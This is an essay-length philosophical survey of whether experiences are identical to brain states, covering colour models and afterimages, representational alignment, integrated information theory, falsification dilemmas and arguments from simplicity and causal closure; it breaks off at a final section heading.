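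He left open where the cells are, but suggested the retina, the thalamus or area V4 of the cortex. The rivalry experiments are evidence against the retina, because cells there keep responding to an image after the viewer has stopped seeing it.

### Colours that no surface has

If you stare at a red circle for twenty seconds, your red–green cells become fatigued. In Churchland's example, their activity starts at 95 and falls to about 55. When you then look at a grey surface, their activity would normally return to 50, but the 40-point loss carries over and brings it down to 10. That level codes for green, so you see a green circle on the grey. In general, the model adds the accumulated fatigue (here −40) to the response the next surface would normally produce.

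On grey this gives ordinary afterimages. On other backgrounds the sum can fall outside the solid. Suppose that you stare at a yellow circle and then at something black:

1. The yellow produces (50, 100, 58).
2. Suppose that fatigue takes the cells four-fifths of the way back to grey. The accumulated change is then (0, −40, −7).
3. A black area in a bright surround, with L, M and S at 0 and B at 100, would normally produce (50, 50, 0).
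4. The sum is (50, 10, −7). Cells can't be less than inactive, so the result is (50, 10, 0).

This is almost as blue as the saturated blue above, and as dark as black. No surface can look like that in normal conditions. The third equation gives W = 0 only when all three cones are at 0 and B is at 100, and then R and Y are both 50, which means no hue. Churchland called such colours chimerical, and this one "stygian blue". The model predicts other kinds of chimerical colour too.

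| Stare at | Then look at | Predicted afterimage |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Black | A blue as dark as black |
| Red | White | A green as bright as white, which seems to glow |
| Pale blue-green | Saturated orange | An orange stronger than any surface colour |

The model predicts that staring at white and then at a saturated blue should also produce stygian blue, but that it should fade differently from the version seen on black. The version on black should lose its blueness and stay dark, because the yellow–blue cells are the ones recovering, while the version on blue should lose its darkness and stay blue. The model also predicts that attempts to produce an extra-strong red or green should have little effect, because saturated red and green already lie at the edge of the cube.

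Churchland reported that the dark afterimage looks as dark as its black surroundings and yet bluish, and that the dark version of yellow may look like an unfamiliar brown. He counted 2,809 combinations of a colour to stare at and a background, tried 280 of them himself, and found the model strikingly accurate. But he knew what he was supposed to see, and he said that such informal trials were not adequate grounds for believing the theory. He asked visual psychologists to test a large number of people who didn't know the predictions.

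The model also rules out some colours. R is a single number that can't be above and below 50 at once, so nothing should look reddish green. But in the 1980s Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida reported that some people saw such colours when an eye tracker kept a red and green image still on the retina. They guessed that they had bypassed the opponent stage. Scientific American's *"Impossible" Colors* reports that observers' perceptions varied, that asking artists for descriptions did not help, and that the need for a special eye tracker made the experiment hard to repeat. If the colours are real, the three numbers cannot be all there is to a colour experience.

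### What controlled measurements have found

Twenty years after Churchland's paper, Witzel (2025), in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*, measured ordinary afterimages under controlled conditions. In one experiment, 31 people stared at each of eight colours for 20 seconds and then chose which of nine comparison colours best matched the afterimage on a grey disc. For six of the eight colours, the afterimage differed significantly from the directly opposite hue in the usual opponent account. In a naming task, people called the afterimage of red "blue" and that of yellow "purple", whereas Churchland's rule gives green for red and blue for yellow.

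The results fit a model in which the cones adapt rather than the opponent cells. Each cone's response to the grey depends on how strongly the earlier colour excited it:

(response to grey − response to earlier colour) / response to earlier colour

Dividing gives a different result from subtracting, which is what opponent-cell fatigue would do. Dividing shifts afterimages towards three hues, one for each kind of cone. Across the eight colours, the predicted and measured departures from the opposite hue correlated at 0.98. In a further experiment, ten people adjusted a patch to match the afterimages of 72 colours. Predictions and measurements correlated at 0.88 for the departures in hue and 0.90 for the strength of the colour.

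Churchland had considered cone fatigue and rejected it, partly because he thought opponent-cell fatigue fitted the colours of afterimages much better. Witzel's measurements contradict him on this. They threaten the prediction of chimerical colours, though not the identity of colour experiences with opponent-cell activity, since tired cones would still change what the opponent cells do. By Churchland's own equations, W can be 0 only if R and Y are neutral, however tired the cones are. A tired cone responds less to light, but black supplies hardly any light, so the fatigue makes little difference. If only the cones adapt, someone who stares at yellow and then at a perfect black should see black.

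Witzel tested afterimages only on grey, so stygian blue could still be real. A test would need a background much blacker than printed ink, which reflects some light. If people who didn't know the prediction saw a blue as dark as that background, something beyond the cones would have to be adapting.

Researchers have since produced a new colour without using fatigue. Any natural light that excites the M cones also excites some L or S cones. Fong, Doyle and colleagues got around this by mapping one or two thousand cones in each subject's eye, tracking the eye's movements and aiming laser pulses at the M cones alone (*Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, 2025). The five subjects made 222 colour matches. They described the new colour, which the researchers named "olo", as an extraordinarily saturated blue-green, and had to add white to it before it would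 match even the purest teal light. When the researchers deliberately aimed the pulses two cones off target, the colour shifted back towards the ordinary colour of the laser.

Physiology correctly predicted that a colour outside the natural range was possible. Churchland's network does less well at predicting what the colour is like. With M cones at 100 and the other cones at 0, R is 0 and Y is 75, which should be an intense *yellowish* green, but people described the colour as "teal" or "green, a little blue". Stray light does not easily explain this mismatch, although about two-thirds of the captured light reached neighbouring cones. Stray light on L cones should have made the colour yellower still. Stray light on S cones could have made it bluer, but people still called it blue-green or green when the researchers used a laser that barely affects those cones.

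So the simple wiring is probably incorrect for yellow and blue. Another set of neural coordinates might do better, and an identity theorist could look for one. But the close match in overall shape, Churchland's main evidence, did not guarantee that the details were right.

### Comparing geometries without labels

Researchers can compare structures more exactly by asking people to rate how different each pair of colours looks. A computer then treats the ratings as distances between the colours. A set of 93 colours gives 4,278 pairs, enough to determine a detailed geometry. Researchers can construct a neural geometry in the same way, from how much the brain's activity patterns differ between the colours in each pair.

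The usual method is to correlate the two lists of distances, which assumes we already know which item in one list corresponds to which item in the other. Unsupervised alignment finds these matches from the distances alone. Suppose someone rates red and orange as 2 apart, orange and green as 6, and red and green as 7. A second list has letters instead of names, with A and B 6 apart, B and C 2 apart, and A and C 7 apart. Only orange is 2 from one colour and 6 from the other, so B must be orange, which makes C red and A green.

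Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport does this for large sets and noisy data. Let dᵢⱼ be the distance between items i and j in one geometry, and d′ₖₗ the distance between items k and l in the other. The computer looks for a matching T, where Tᵢₖ is how much of item i it assigns to item k, that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ (dᵢⱼ − d′ₖₗ)² Tᵢₖ Tⱼₗ

The sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Each term penalizes matching a pair of items to a pair that is a different distance apart.

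In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment*, Genji Kawakita, Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Masafumi Oizumi and a colleague used the method to compare ratings of 93 colours by people with typical colour vision, people with atypical colour vision and GPT-4, a language model. The ratings of the two groups of people correlated at 0.57, but the alignment matched only 7 of the 93 colours correctly (7.53 per cent). Between the atypical group and GPT-4, the correlation was higher, at 0.67, but the alignment matched only one colour (1.08 per cent), as many as we would expect from guessing. The researchers attribute the failures to subtle differences in structure that come with red–green colour deficiency.

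A correlation can therefore hide a difference that matters a great deal to the people concerned, so we should be cautious about any claim that a neural space and a colour space have "roughly" the same shape.

GPT-4's ratings corresponded in structure to those of people with typical vision. GPT-4 could have produced these ratings without having any experiences, because the human writing it learned from contains a lot of information about which colours are alike. Matching ratings are evidence that two sources carry the same information about colour, but an identity claim needs more evidence than this.

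The test requires comparing a person's ratings with activity in that person's brain. Recent work has done only part of this. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Object Image Similarity Judgments* (2025) applies the method to artificial networks and human judgements about pictures of objects. It also cites a study from the same year in which Ken Takeda, Oizumi and others aligned neural responses to natural scenes across individuals and brain areas. That study compares brains with other brains rather than with ratings. To test an identity for colour, researchers would have to align colour ratings with activity in the proposed area. They would also have to show that the areas they had ruled out align less well, because otherwise the retina might pass the test as easily as the cortex.

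### Whether structure settles the quality

Macpherson, in *Novel Colour Experiences and Their Implications* (2021), regards the match between colour space and physiology as our best example of facts about the brain apparently explaining what an experience is like. But she points out that the match explains only how colours are related to each other, not the particular quality of red. A completely different set of qualities, related in the same ways, would fit the physiology just as well.

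Churchland's equations illustrate a limited version of the problem. If we swap L and M, R becomes 100 − R, while Y and W stay the same. The swap also preserves every distance in the solid, so the solid is its own mirror image. Someone who knew only the distances could not tell the red side from the green side, just as nobody could tell east from west on an unlabelled map of a symmetrical island.

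Real colour experience is less regular. Yellow is lighter than blue, for instance, so exchanging those two would change the structure. With enough irregularities, there might be only one way to match your colours to mine. Another paper by Kawakita, Tsuchiya, Oizumi and others is titled "Is my 'red' your 'red'?", and alignment can at least show whether my red has the same place among my colours as your red has among yours. But irregularity can only rule out a reshuffling of the familiar colours, not a set of unfamiliar qualities arranged in exactly the same way.

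Churchland had two replies. One, which Myin and Zahnoun also give, is that if an experience is identical to a neural state, there is nothing to explain about why they go together. The other is that his theory allows for inverted colours. To produce them, a surgeon would have to reverse the connections from the L and M cones to the red–green cells, and red things would then look green. Churchland accepted that we can imagine the experiences changing without any rewiring, but said this only means we can imagine the theory being false.

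The identity theorist is right that an imagined inversion is not evidence against the theory. But a property dualist can also hold that colour qualities follow opponent-cell activity by a law of nature, and would then predict the same similarities, afterimages and effects of surgery. Both could learn from successful predictions which neural activity matters, but not whether the quality is that activity.

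One way to avoid the problem is to deny that a quality is anything more than its place in a structure. Macpherson's alternative set of qualities would then be the same set.

### Integrated information theory's identity claim

Integrated information theory is supposed to give both a measure of how conscious a system such as a brain is, called Φ, and a description of what its experience is like, based on data about the system. *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) describes it as the first well-formalized theory of consciousness.

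The calculation begins with a set of units, such as neurons, in their present state. For each group of units, one works out what the group's state implies about the system's previous and next states beyond what its parts imply separately. Groups that imply nothing extra are excluded. The remaining groups are called distinctions, and the overlaps among their causes and effects are called relations. Together, the distinctions and relations make up the system's cause–effect structure.

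Supporters of the theory hold that an experience is identical to a structure, the whole pattern of what the neurons can cause and be caused by. They call the identity "explanatory" because each feature of the experience is meant to correspond to a feature of the structure that accounts for it. This identity differs from the one Place and Smart proposed, since the theory treats the neurons as only the substrate of the experience. Inactive neurons can contribute to the structure because their silence also has causes and effects.

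In 2019, Andrew Haun and Giulio Tononi applied the theory to the experience of space. They started from the fact that a visual scene seems spread out, with regions of different sizes that overlap, lie inside one another and join to make larger ones. They simulated a small network in which each unit connects to its neighbours, as in a grid, and calculated its cause–effect structure. The distinctions in that structure overlapped, contained one another and combined in corresponding ways. Parts of the visual cortex have grid-like connections, so this might be why seeing feels spatial.

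The theory also predicts that changing the strength of the connections in such an area would warp the space a person experiences, even if the neurons fired exactly as before. If experiences are patterns of firing, as on Brown's account of brain states, the experience should not change. The two identity claims therefore make different predictions, as a test requires. But people's reports of what they see depend on neurons firing. If none of her neurons fired differently, a person whose experienced space had warped would say and do exactly what she did before, so her reports could not show which prediction was right.

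### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

Kleiner and Hoel argue that this kind of difficulty affects theories of consciousness in general. Testing a theory requires two kinds of data. The internal data, i, might be a brain recording, from which the theory predicts a set P(i) of experiences the person could be having. The report data, r, might be a button press or something the person says, from which the experimenter infers one experience, E(r). The theory fails a test when E(r) is not in P(i).

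Suppose that the two kinds of data are independent, meaning that a physical system could have different internal data and still give the same report. The argument then runs:

1. Some system has internal data i₁ and gives report r.
2. The theory says something informative, so there are other internal data, i₂, for which it predicts a wholly different experience. P(i₁) and P(i₂) have no member in common.
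3. By independence, some possible system has internal data i₂ and also gives report r.
4. The experimenter infers the same experience, E(r), in both cases.
5. E(r) can't be in both P(i₁) and P(i₂), so the theory is wrong about at least one of the systems, unless the inference from r is wrong.

Kleiner and Hoel call the change from one system to the other a substitution. The same reasoning works for every report, so they conclude that either no inference from a report is ever right or the theory is already false. Whenever a theory passes a test, another system would have made it fail, even if nobody builds that system.

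In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued against integrated information theory on the grounds that some networks with feedback loops can be "unfolded" into networks without loops that give the same output for every input. The theory assigns the unfolded network a Φ of zero, so the two networks would behave alike although only one could be conscious. The argument generalizes to other substitutes, such as a computer programmed to respond as a brain does. If saying "it burns" is good evidence of burning pain in any system, a machine that said it without having neural state M would refute the claim that burning pain is M.

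A theorist could try to avoid the problem by tying the internal data to the reports. A behaviourist, for example, equates being conscious with behaving in certain ways, so the prediction and the inference use the same data. Some versions of the global workspace theory arguably come close to this by equating what is conscious with what is available for report. Kleiner and Hoel call the internal data i and the reports r strictly dependent if there is a function f such that i = f(r) in every conceivable case. The report then fixes the internal data, so no experiment could find an unexpected combination of the two. They prove that a theory with this dependence is either already falsified or can't be falsified by any experiment.

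### Replies to the dilemma

The argument seems to count equally against tests of theories of temperature, which also compare two sets of data. Kleiner and Hoel answer that we have separate access to temperature and molecular motion, because a thermometer reading depends on the temperature and a measurement of molecular motion depends on the molecules. In an experiment on consciousness, the physical system determines both the brain recording and the report, and nothing measures the experience directly.

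An identity theorist should not accept this contrast as it stands. If the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its molecules, the thermometer is responding to the molecules too. If burning pain is M activity, then when M causes a report, the pain causes it. If we rigged a thermometer to read 37 °C whatever the temperature, we would blame the thermometer, not the theory of heat. We would know it was rigged because we can check it against other thermometers and know how they work, but we have no instrument for checking reports of pain that doesn't itself depend on other reports.

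Ganesh (2020) defends functionalism in *No Substitute for Functionalism* by arguing that substitutions do not exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. Hoel extends the dilemma to functionalist and computational theories in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025). He considers replacing a system with the shortest program that computes the same function. If the theory's prediction changes, it conflicts with the output, which stays the same. If the prediction doesn't change, no detail of the original program mattered, and the theory is trivial. Ganesh's defence is of little use to type identity theorists, who expect the kind of physical process to make a difference.

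She does better to restrict the claim to human beings, as the rewritten claim about pain already does. A computer that says "it burns" is then not a counterexample, because its words are not the same kind of evidence as a person's. Kleiner and Hoel object that this would make animal behaviour worthless as evidence, although consciousness researchers use it all the time. They add that substitutions may be possible within human brains, especially if experimenters interfere with the brain, for example by sending magnetic pulses through the skull.

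The objection about animals is serious for anyone who says that only human reports can ever count, but less serious for someone who says that a report counts when we have reason to think it has the usual kind of cause. Independence requires that the internal data could change while the report stays fixed, and experiments would have to show whether human brains allow this. If M is one of the normal causes of people saying "it burns", experimenters may find it very hard to remove M and leave the sincere report. But the report and the internal data are not strictly dependent either, because people in pain can keep quiet and people without pain can lie.

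Kleiner and Hoel call a relation between these extremes "lenient dependency". They accepted that neither of their theorems would apply to it, but said they knew of no existing theory or testing method that provided it. An identity theorist could try to provide it by tracing how M leads to speech and what can interrupt the process. She would have to learn this from experiments. If she simply defined M as whatever makes people say "it burns", no report could contradict her theory, as at the earlier extreme.

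## Deciding between identity and other explanations of the same evidence

If burning pain and the activity of mechanism M always occurred together, one explanation would be that they are identical, but several others would fit the same evidence.

### Six explanations of one correlation

In *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, Kriegel sorts the possible explanations into six kinds, three of which are causal. M might cause burning pain, as striking a match causes it to light. Burning pain might instead cause M, since causes sometimes run in the unexpected direction. For example, Tucson, Arizona, has the largest concentration of people with asthma in the United States because people with severe asthma move there for the very dry air. Or a third thing might cause both, as falling air pressure causes both a drop in the barometer and a coming storm.

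The other three explanations are about what something consists in. Shoplifting always goes with breaking the law because shoplifting *is* breaking the law. Similarly, physicalists think that M constitutes the pain, and identity is the strictest version of this answer. Idealists, who think that the physical world ultimately consists of experience, say instead that experience constitutes M. Dual-aspect monists and some others think that a third thing underlies both M and the pain.

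Most philosophers take two of these answers more seriously than the rest, namely that M causes the pain and that M constitutes it. Polák and Marvan's argument against the causal answer assumes physicalism, so it won't persuade a dualist. Could an experiment rule out the causal answer without that assumption?

The same timing can fit both dualism and the identity theory, even though a cause usually comes before its effect and nothing comes before itself. The brain is always active, so any neural state that starts at the same moment as a pain follows earlier neural states. Suppose that one neural state regularly leads to another a few milliseconds later, and that a burning pain starts at the same moment as the later state. Both states then correlate with the pain. A dualist can say that the earlier state causes the pain, and an identity theorist can say that the later state is the pain.

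Measuring the delay more precisely would not help either. To subtract the time people take to notice a pain, researchers could trace the signal through the brain to the activity that accompanies noticing. But noticing a pain is also a conscious state. To know when it happened, they would need to know whether that activity is the noticing or causes it an instant later, which is the question they were trying to answer.

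Kriegel also considers looking for intermediate steps. A series of chemical reactions comes between the striking of a match and the flame, whereas nothing comes between water and H₂O. Finding no steps between M and the pain wouldn't favour identity over property dualism, however. Chalmers and other property dualists regard experience as fundamental, like electric charge, and fundamental causes act without intermediate steps, so they would also expect researchers to find none. Kriegel can't think of another test, though he allows that this may be a failure of imagination.

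### Strict laws, grounding and loose links

A property dualist who expects a perfect correlation says that strict laws of nature connect neural states with experiences. On this view, M never occurs without burning pain in our world, but it could have if the laws had been different.

Other philosophers deny that M is the pain but still want to be physicalists. Jonathan Schaffer, for example, holds that neural or functional states *ground* experiences, meaning that the experiences exist in virtue of those states but are not identical to them. In a typical example of grounding, the fact that a piece of cheese is perforated grounds the fact that there is a hole in it, and on Schaffer's view the hole is distinct from the cheese. If M grounds burning pain, then M could not have occurred without the pain, whatever the laws of nature.

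Pautz (2020), in *How to Achieve the Physicalist Dream*, argues that grounding physicalism, on which a physical state M grounds pain, is much closer to dualism than it sounds. Both sides say that M and the pain are distinct but systematically connected, and both can accept that the intensity of pain rises in proportion to the firing rate in the somatosensory cortex. They differ only in whether they call the connection a law of nature or a grounding law. Pautz suggests replacing the two technical terms with the made-up verbs "bling" and "zing", after which the dispute no longer seems very deep. The two sides still disagree about whether M could have occurred without pain in some other possible world, but no experiment can test this.

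Two observations could separate some of these views. The first would be that burning pain accompanies M only 97 per cent of the time, and no finer description of M removes the exceptions. M would then not be identical to the pain, nor would it ground the pain, since philosophers generally take grounding to be all or nothing. A dualist could still say that a law links the two, because laws of nature can be probabilistic. Pautz notes that there is no such evidence at present. The second observation would be burning pain without M. Type identity rules this out, but grounding need not, since something else might ground the same kind of pain.

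### Manzotti's apple

Riccardo Manzotti thinks that Place and Smart were right to look for an identity but chose the wrong physical thing. In *Mind-Object Identity* (2019), he imagines a woman looking at a red, round, shiny apple. Nothing in her brain has all of these properties, so Manzotti concludes that her experience of the apple is the apple itself.

Manzotti thinks the brain is necessary for experience in the way a dam is necessary for an artificial lake. The lake consists of water, and the dam is not part of it. So he too can expect a perfect correlation between experiences and brain activity. In *The boundaries and location of consciousness as identity theories deem fit* (2021), he accuses most other theorists of a "fallacy of the center", the unargued assumption that the mind must be in the middle of the body or at least spread out from there.

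One objection is that the same apple looks different to different people. Manzotti replies that objects have their properties relative to other objects, as a car has one speed relative to the road and another relative to a passing train. A canvas may be white relative to a rested eye and bluish-green relative to an eye that has been staring at red. Another objection is that people dream of things that aren't there. Manzotti says that a dream of a pink flying elephant consists of real objects from the dreamer's past, such as a pink building, an elephant at the zoo and a bird. The building may no longer exist, but the same is true of a star that we can still see.

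Manzotti accepts that his theory would fail if somebody hallucinated a basic ingredient, such as a colour, that had never been part of their world. He points out that people born blind don't report colours in their dreams. A brain identity theorist can explain this equally well, since blind people's brains may never have developed the relevant activity. To decide between the two theories, experimenters would have to produce that activity in someone who had never seen colour. The brain identity theorist expects the person to see a colour for the first time, and Manzotti doesn't. But a visual cortex that has never received signals from the eyes may be incapable of the activity, so the experiment might be impossible.

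The argument from the apple also assumes that an experience of something red must itself be red. If Place's reply about the green after-image is right, this assumption is false, and the lack of anything red in the brain is no reason to think the experience is outside the brain.

### Marvan and Polák's reply

Manzotti agrees with Polák and Marvan's 2018 defence of mind–brain identity that identity is the only workable physicalist answer. But he objects that they "lack a convincing explanation" of why a type of experience should be identical to a type of neural process. Marvan and Polák (2022), in *Neurocentrist identity theory and neuro-phenomenal typing*, accept this criticism and try to provide an explanation. They borrow Pautz's argument that similarities between experiences match similarities between neural responses much better than they match similarities between objects.

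Blue surfaces reflect light in much the same way as green ones and differently from purple ones, yet blue looks more like purple. Activity patterns in area V4 of the visual cortex match how the colours look. Musks smell alike although their molecules differ widely, and similarities between smells correspond to patterns in a part of the human brain that handles smell. Honeybees trained on one scent respond similarly to other scents that produce similar patterns in their brains, though this is direct evidence only of how bees behave and indirect evidence of what they experience.

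Marvan and Polák also cite a study of pain by Robert Coghill and colleagues, who applied the same physical stimuli to people who differed in their sensitivity to pain. The highly sensitive people had more frequent and stronger activity in three areas of the cortex, but the researchers found no significant difference at earlier stages of processing. If the pain were identical to something outside the body, it would be hard to explain why the same stimulus hurts some people more than others. Marvan and Polák also say it isn't clear which external object a pain would be.

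This evidence counts strongly against identifying experiences with objects as physicists describe them. Manzotti can reply that he means objects relative to a body, and that relative to human eyes and brains a blue surface really is more like a purple one. But then the nervous system determines which objects are alike, and the apple's physical make-up explains much less than he suggested with his example.

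Marvan and Polák say that the match between neural and experienced similarities can't prove the identity theory. They are writing for people who already accept some identity and want to know where to look for it. A dualist can attribute the match to laws of nature, as with Churchland's colours.

### What a long run of matches can settle

Bayes' theorem makes it possible to calculate how far the evidence favours one view over another. Each view starts with a prior, the probability someone gives it before seeing the data. To get the posterior, the probability after seeing the data, one multiplies the prior by the probability of those data if the view is true, then divides by the total for all the views:

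P(view given data) = P(view) × P(data given view) / P(data)

Suppose someone gives identity a prior of 0.4, strict dualist laws 0.2, and a loose link between M and pain 0.4. Researchers then test M and burning pain many times and never find one without the other. Assuming perfect instruments, this result is certain if identity or the strict laws are true, and has a probability of, say, 0.1 if the link is loose. For example, a link that fails on average once in a hundred trials would hold for 230 trials in a row about one time in ten.

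| View | Prior | Probability of the data | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| Strict dualist laws | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.3125 |
| Loose link | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.0625 |

The products add up to 0.64, and dividing each by 0.64 gives the posterior probabilities. The probability of the loose link has fallen from 0.4 to about 0.06. Identity and the strict laws have both become more probable, and identity is still exactly twice as probable as the strict laws.

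Another 230 trials without an exception would reduce the probability of the loose link to less than 0.01, with identity at about 0.66 and strict laws at about 0.33. Identity can never rise above two-thirds, however long the experiment continues, because its ratio to strict laws stays at two to one. Someone who started with 0.3 for both identity and strict laws would have ended the first run with about 0.47 for each. Grounding would also make the data certain, so if we added it to the table, its ratio to identity would not change either.

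Other data could change the ratio if the two views gave them different probabilities. Suppose an identity theorist is certain that similar experiences go with similar neural states, while a dualist thinks the laws of nature have only an even chance of being so orderly. Finding that similar experiences do go with similar neural states would then raise the odds for identity from 2:1 to 4:1. But not every dualist would accept the even chance. Chalmers hopes the laws will turn out to be systematic, and the finding would not count against a dualist who had predicted it.

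Since more matches can't settle the rest, the two-to-one starting odds need a justification of their own.

### Place's rule applied to the rivals

Place's rule was that two observations are of the same event when the scientific account directly explains the everyday observation, as moving charges explain a flash of lightning. A dualist may think that M causes the pain, and that the pain makes a patient say "it burns". The pain is then a causal step between M and the words, as the sea is between the moon and the tide records. If physiologists found no gap in the path from M to the tongue, she could still say that the pain is a side effect with no influence on the words. But by Place's rule the words would then report M, because M would directly explain them.

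Place thought that a physiologist who had explained why people describe their experiences as they do had explained everything that needed explaining. His rule favours identity for anyone who agrees, but this is one of the main things that dualists deny. A dualist will probably answer that she wanted an explanation of the hurting itself, not of the words people use to describe it.

### Whether the simpler view is more likely to be true

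Smart preferred identity mainly because it is simpler. Pautz, in an earlier draft of *How to Achieve the Physicalist Dream*, separates two easily confused complaints in Smart's paper. One is that dualists need many extra laws connecting brain states with experiences. The other is that these laws would be unlike anything else in nature. For billions of years there were only increasingly complex arrangements of physical parts. Then brains evolved and, according to the dualist, a wholly new kind of thing appeared.

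Pautz calls the dualist's difficulty the T-shirt problem, after physicists' hope of finding fundamental laws short enough to print on a T-shirt. The problem may be worse than it looks, because if a fundamental law can mention only fundamental things, a law about M would have to describe M particle by particle. An identity theorist needs no such law, because on that theory the increase in neural firing and the increase in pain are the same increase.

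Grounding theorists have the T-shirt problem too, because they need one grounding principle wherever a dualist needs one law. So Pautz thinks that simplicity gives us no reason to prefer grounding to dualism, and that anyone who wants to be a physicalist should choose identity. However, the identity he has in mind might be with either a brain state or a functional state, such as being in some state or other that plays the causal role of pain. Simplicity therefore supports M less directly than it supports physicalism.

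Kriegel asks why a simpler theory should be more likely to be true. The answer is clear in some cases, such as the tailbones that humans and monkeys both have. If the two share an ancestor, the tailbone had to originate only once, and one event is more probable than two independent ones. If two independent events have probabilities of 70 and 50 per cent, the probability of both is 35 per cent. But this reasoning counts events of a kind that both hypotheses accept. Identity theorists and dualists disagree about how many *kinds* of thing there are, and nobody knows how to assign probabilities to the number of kinds.

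Kriegel is right that the arithmetic doesn't carry over, but we do use simplicity to judge between explanations that fit the same evidence. If someone claimed that an undetectable spirit accompanied every magnet by a strict law of nature, the claim would fit all the evidence, but hardly anyone would think it as likely as not. The dualist has a better case than the believer in spirits, because everyone agrees that pains exist and she denies only that they are neural activity. Simplicity gives her a reason to accept the identity unless something counts against it, but she thinks that arguments like Black's and Kripke's do.

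### Whether an identity explains a correlation

Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin have argued that we should accept the identity because it gives the best explanation of the correlation. Eronen (2014), in *Hypothetical Identities*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. For every kind of experience there is a kind of physical state such that a person has the experience if and only if he or she is in that state.
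2. One possible explanation is that each kind of experience is identical to the corresponding kind of physical state.
3. No other explanation is as good.
4. So the identity theory is true.

Jaegwon Kim rejected the second line of argument. He said that scientists explain correlations mainly by finding a single process underneath both things or a common cause, and generally not by declaring the two things identical. McLaughlin answered with the example of James Clerk Maxwell, the nineteenth-century physicist who identified light with electromagnetic waves. This identity explains why light is present when and only when electromagnetic waves of the right kind are present.

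Eronen thinks that Kim underrated identities and that McLaughlin misread Maxwell. Maxwell had calculated how fast electromagnetic waves should travel, and the answer was very close to the measured speed of light. He proposed that light and these waves are identical to explain why they share a speed. He did not reason from the fact that they always occur together. His proposal remained a hypothesis until Heinrich Hertz showed in the 1880s that electromagnetic waves reflect, refract and interfere as light does.

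Eronen finds the same pattern in research on the retina. In 1969 Horace Barlow and William Levick described very rare cells in the cat's retina that responded sluggishly to light, and more strongly to brighter light. Other researchers later found rare retinal cells that contained the pigment melanopsin and behaved in the same way. This made it very likely that they were the same cells, though nobody had confirmed it when Eronen wrote. By contrast, Eronen says that nobody should conclude that being three-dimensional and having a volume are the same property just because everything with one has the other.

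This is a good objection to arguing from bare correlation, though it has less force against the evidence about similarity. If the distances between experienced colours match the distances between neural patterns, then the experiences and the neural states share more than a time and place. Arguing from such a match is closer to Maxwell's reasoning, though weaker. A speed is the same quantity for light and for electromagnetic waves, but researchers have to choose how to measure the distance between two colours and between two patterns of firing, so a match may depend partly on their choices.

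### The complaint that identity is a brute fact

A common complaint is that we have to accept "burning pain is M" without an explanation of why it is true. In *The Nature of Subjective Experience* (2026), a conversation with the writer Tony Sobrado, McLaughlin answers much as Myin and Zahnoun do, that an identity needs a justification rather than an explanation. He thinks the correlations could provide that justification.

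The strict laws would be unexplained too if they were fundamental. McLaughlin accepts that physics has fundamental laws that nothing explains, but finds it "enormously implausible" that laws about brains and feelings are among them. A law of nature that joins M with burning pain might have joined M with an itch instead, so it makes sense to ask why it didn't. This question doesn't arise for an identity, because if M is burning pain, there is no second thing for M to be joined with.

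A dualist may reply that the identity theorist needs as many identities as the dualist needs laws, and can't deduce them either. It's true that both have as much to learn. But the identity theorist's list would be like a dictionary, which can be long without adding to the number of things in the world. McLaughlin expects that nobody will ever deduce one vocabulary from the other, however much neuroscience advances, but like Papineau he doesn't think this shows a gap between the things the vocabularies describe.

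### The argument from physical causes

Papineau's main reason for accepting physicalism is that it lets experiences have effects. The argument starts from the idea that physical causes are complete, which means that one never has to leave physics to find enough causes for a physical event:

1. Burning pain has physical effects, such as a wince.
2. Every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
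3. The wince doesn't have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So the pain is a physical cause of the wince.

The correlation with M would then show which physical cause it is.

McLaughlin explains the problem a dualist faces in rejecting the third line. Sometimes an effect has two sufficient causes, as when two people shoot a man at once and either bullet would have killed him. But with only one bullet, he would have died at a slightly different time or in a slightly different way. If a non-physical pain were merely a second cause of the wince, the wince would have been exactly the same without the pain.

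A dualist can instead deny the first line and say that experiences have no effects. T. H. Huxley, the nineteenth-century biologist, held this view, which philosophers call epiphenomenalism. It implies that your pain does not help cause your belief that you are in pain. McLaughlin considers this absurd but admits that nobody can rule it out by reasoning alone. An epiphenomenalist can still treat reports of pain as evidence of pain by saying that M causes both, just as a drop in air pressure causes both a barometer's fall and a storm.

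A determined dualist should examine the second line. It is supported by the success of physics and physiology, which have never needed a non-physical force to explain how something moves. Nobody has traced every cause of a wince, though, so the line is a generalization from other cases, although a well-supported one. I expect it to worry a dualist more than Smart's appeal to simplicity does, since physiologists could in principle discover that it was false.

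The argument is less effective against grounding. A clay statue and its clay both dent the cushion under them, and people don't object that the dent has too many causes. A grounding theorist can say that the pain and M are related in a similar way, so that they are two things but not two *separate* causes. But Pautz thinks grounding theorists account for the effects of experience no better than dualists do.

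### Pautz's case against identity

Pautz thinks identity is the best form of physicalism, but he is inclined to reject it. His main reasons concern what he calls sensible qualities, such as the red a person sees or the smell of a lemon.

In one of his arguments, he imagines changing a quality by very small steps. If you start with red and keep moving to a colour almost identical to the last, you may reach orange or purple, but you will never reach a sound. Yet by changing the firing of one neuron after another, you could turn the pattern that goes with seeing red into the one that goes with hearing a trumpet. So colours have a property that neural patterns lack, and by Leibniz's law they are not neural patterns.

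The argument depends on the principle that anything almost exactly like a colour is also a colour. This sounds as obvious as the principle that removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, which can't be true every time. Nobody knows what a person would experience halfway between the two neural patterns. It might be nothing, or something that is neither clearly a colour nor clearly a sound. Pautz can reply that colours, unlike heaps, don't gradually become other things. But our evidence for this comes from ordinary experiences, and hardly any of those would lie on the path between the patterns.

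Pautz also argues that no neural property is a good candidate for redness. When you watch a tomato roll to the right, you experience something round and moving, and these are plainly not properties of anything in your head. He asks why redness should be different. An identity theorist can agree with him about redness because, like Place, she identifies only the *experience* of red with neural activity. But she must then explain what the redness is. She might say that it is a property of the tomato, or that there is only the experience of representing the tomato as red.

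Pautz accepts that, if he is right to reject identity, his comparison of grounding with dualism leaves him no way to choose between them.

### Identities as working hypotheses

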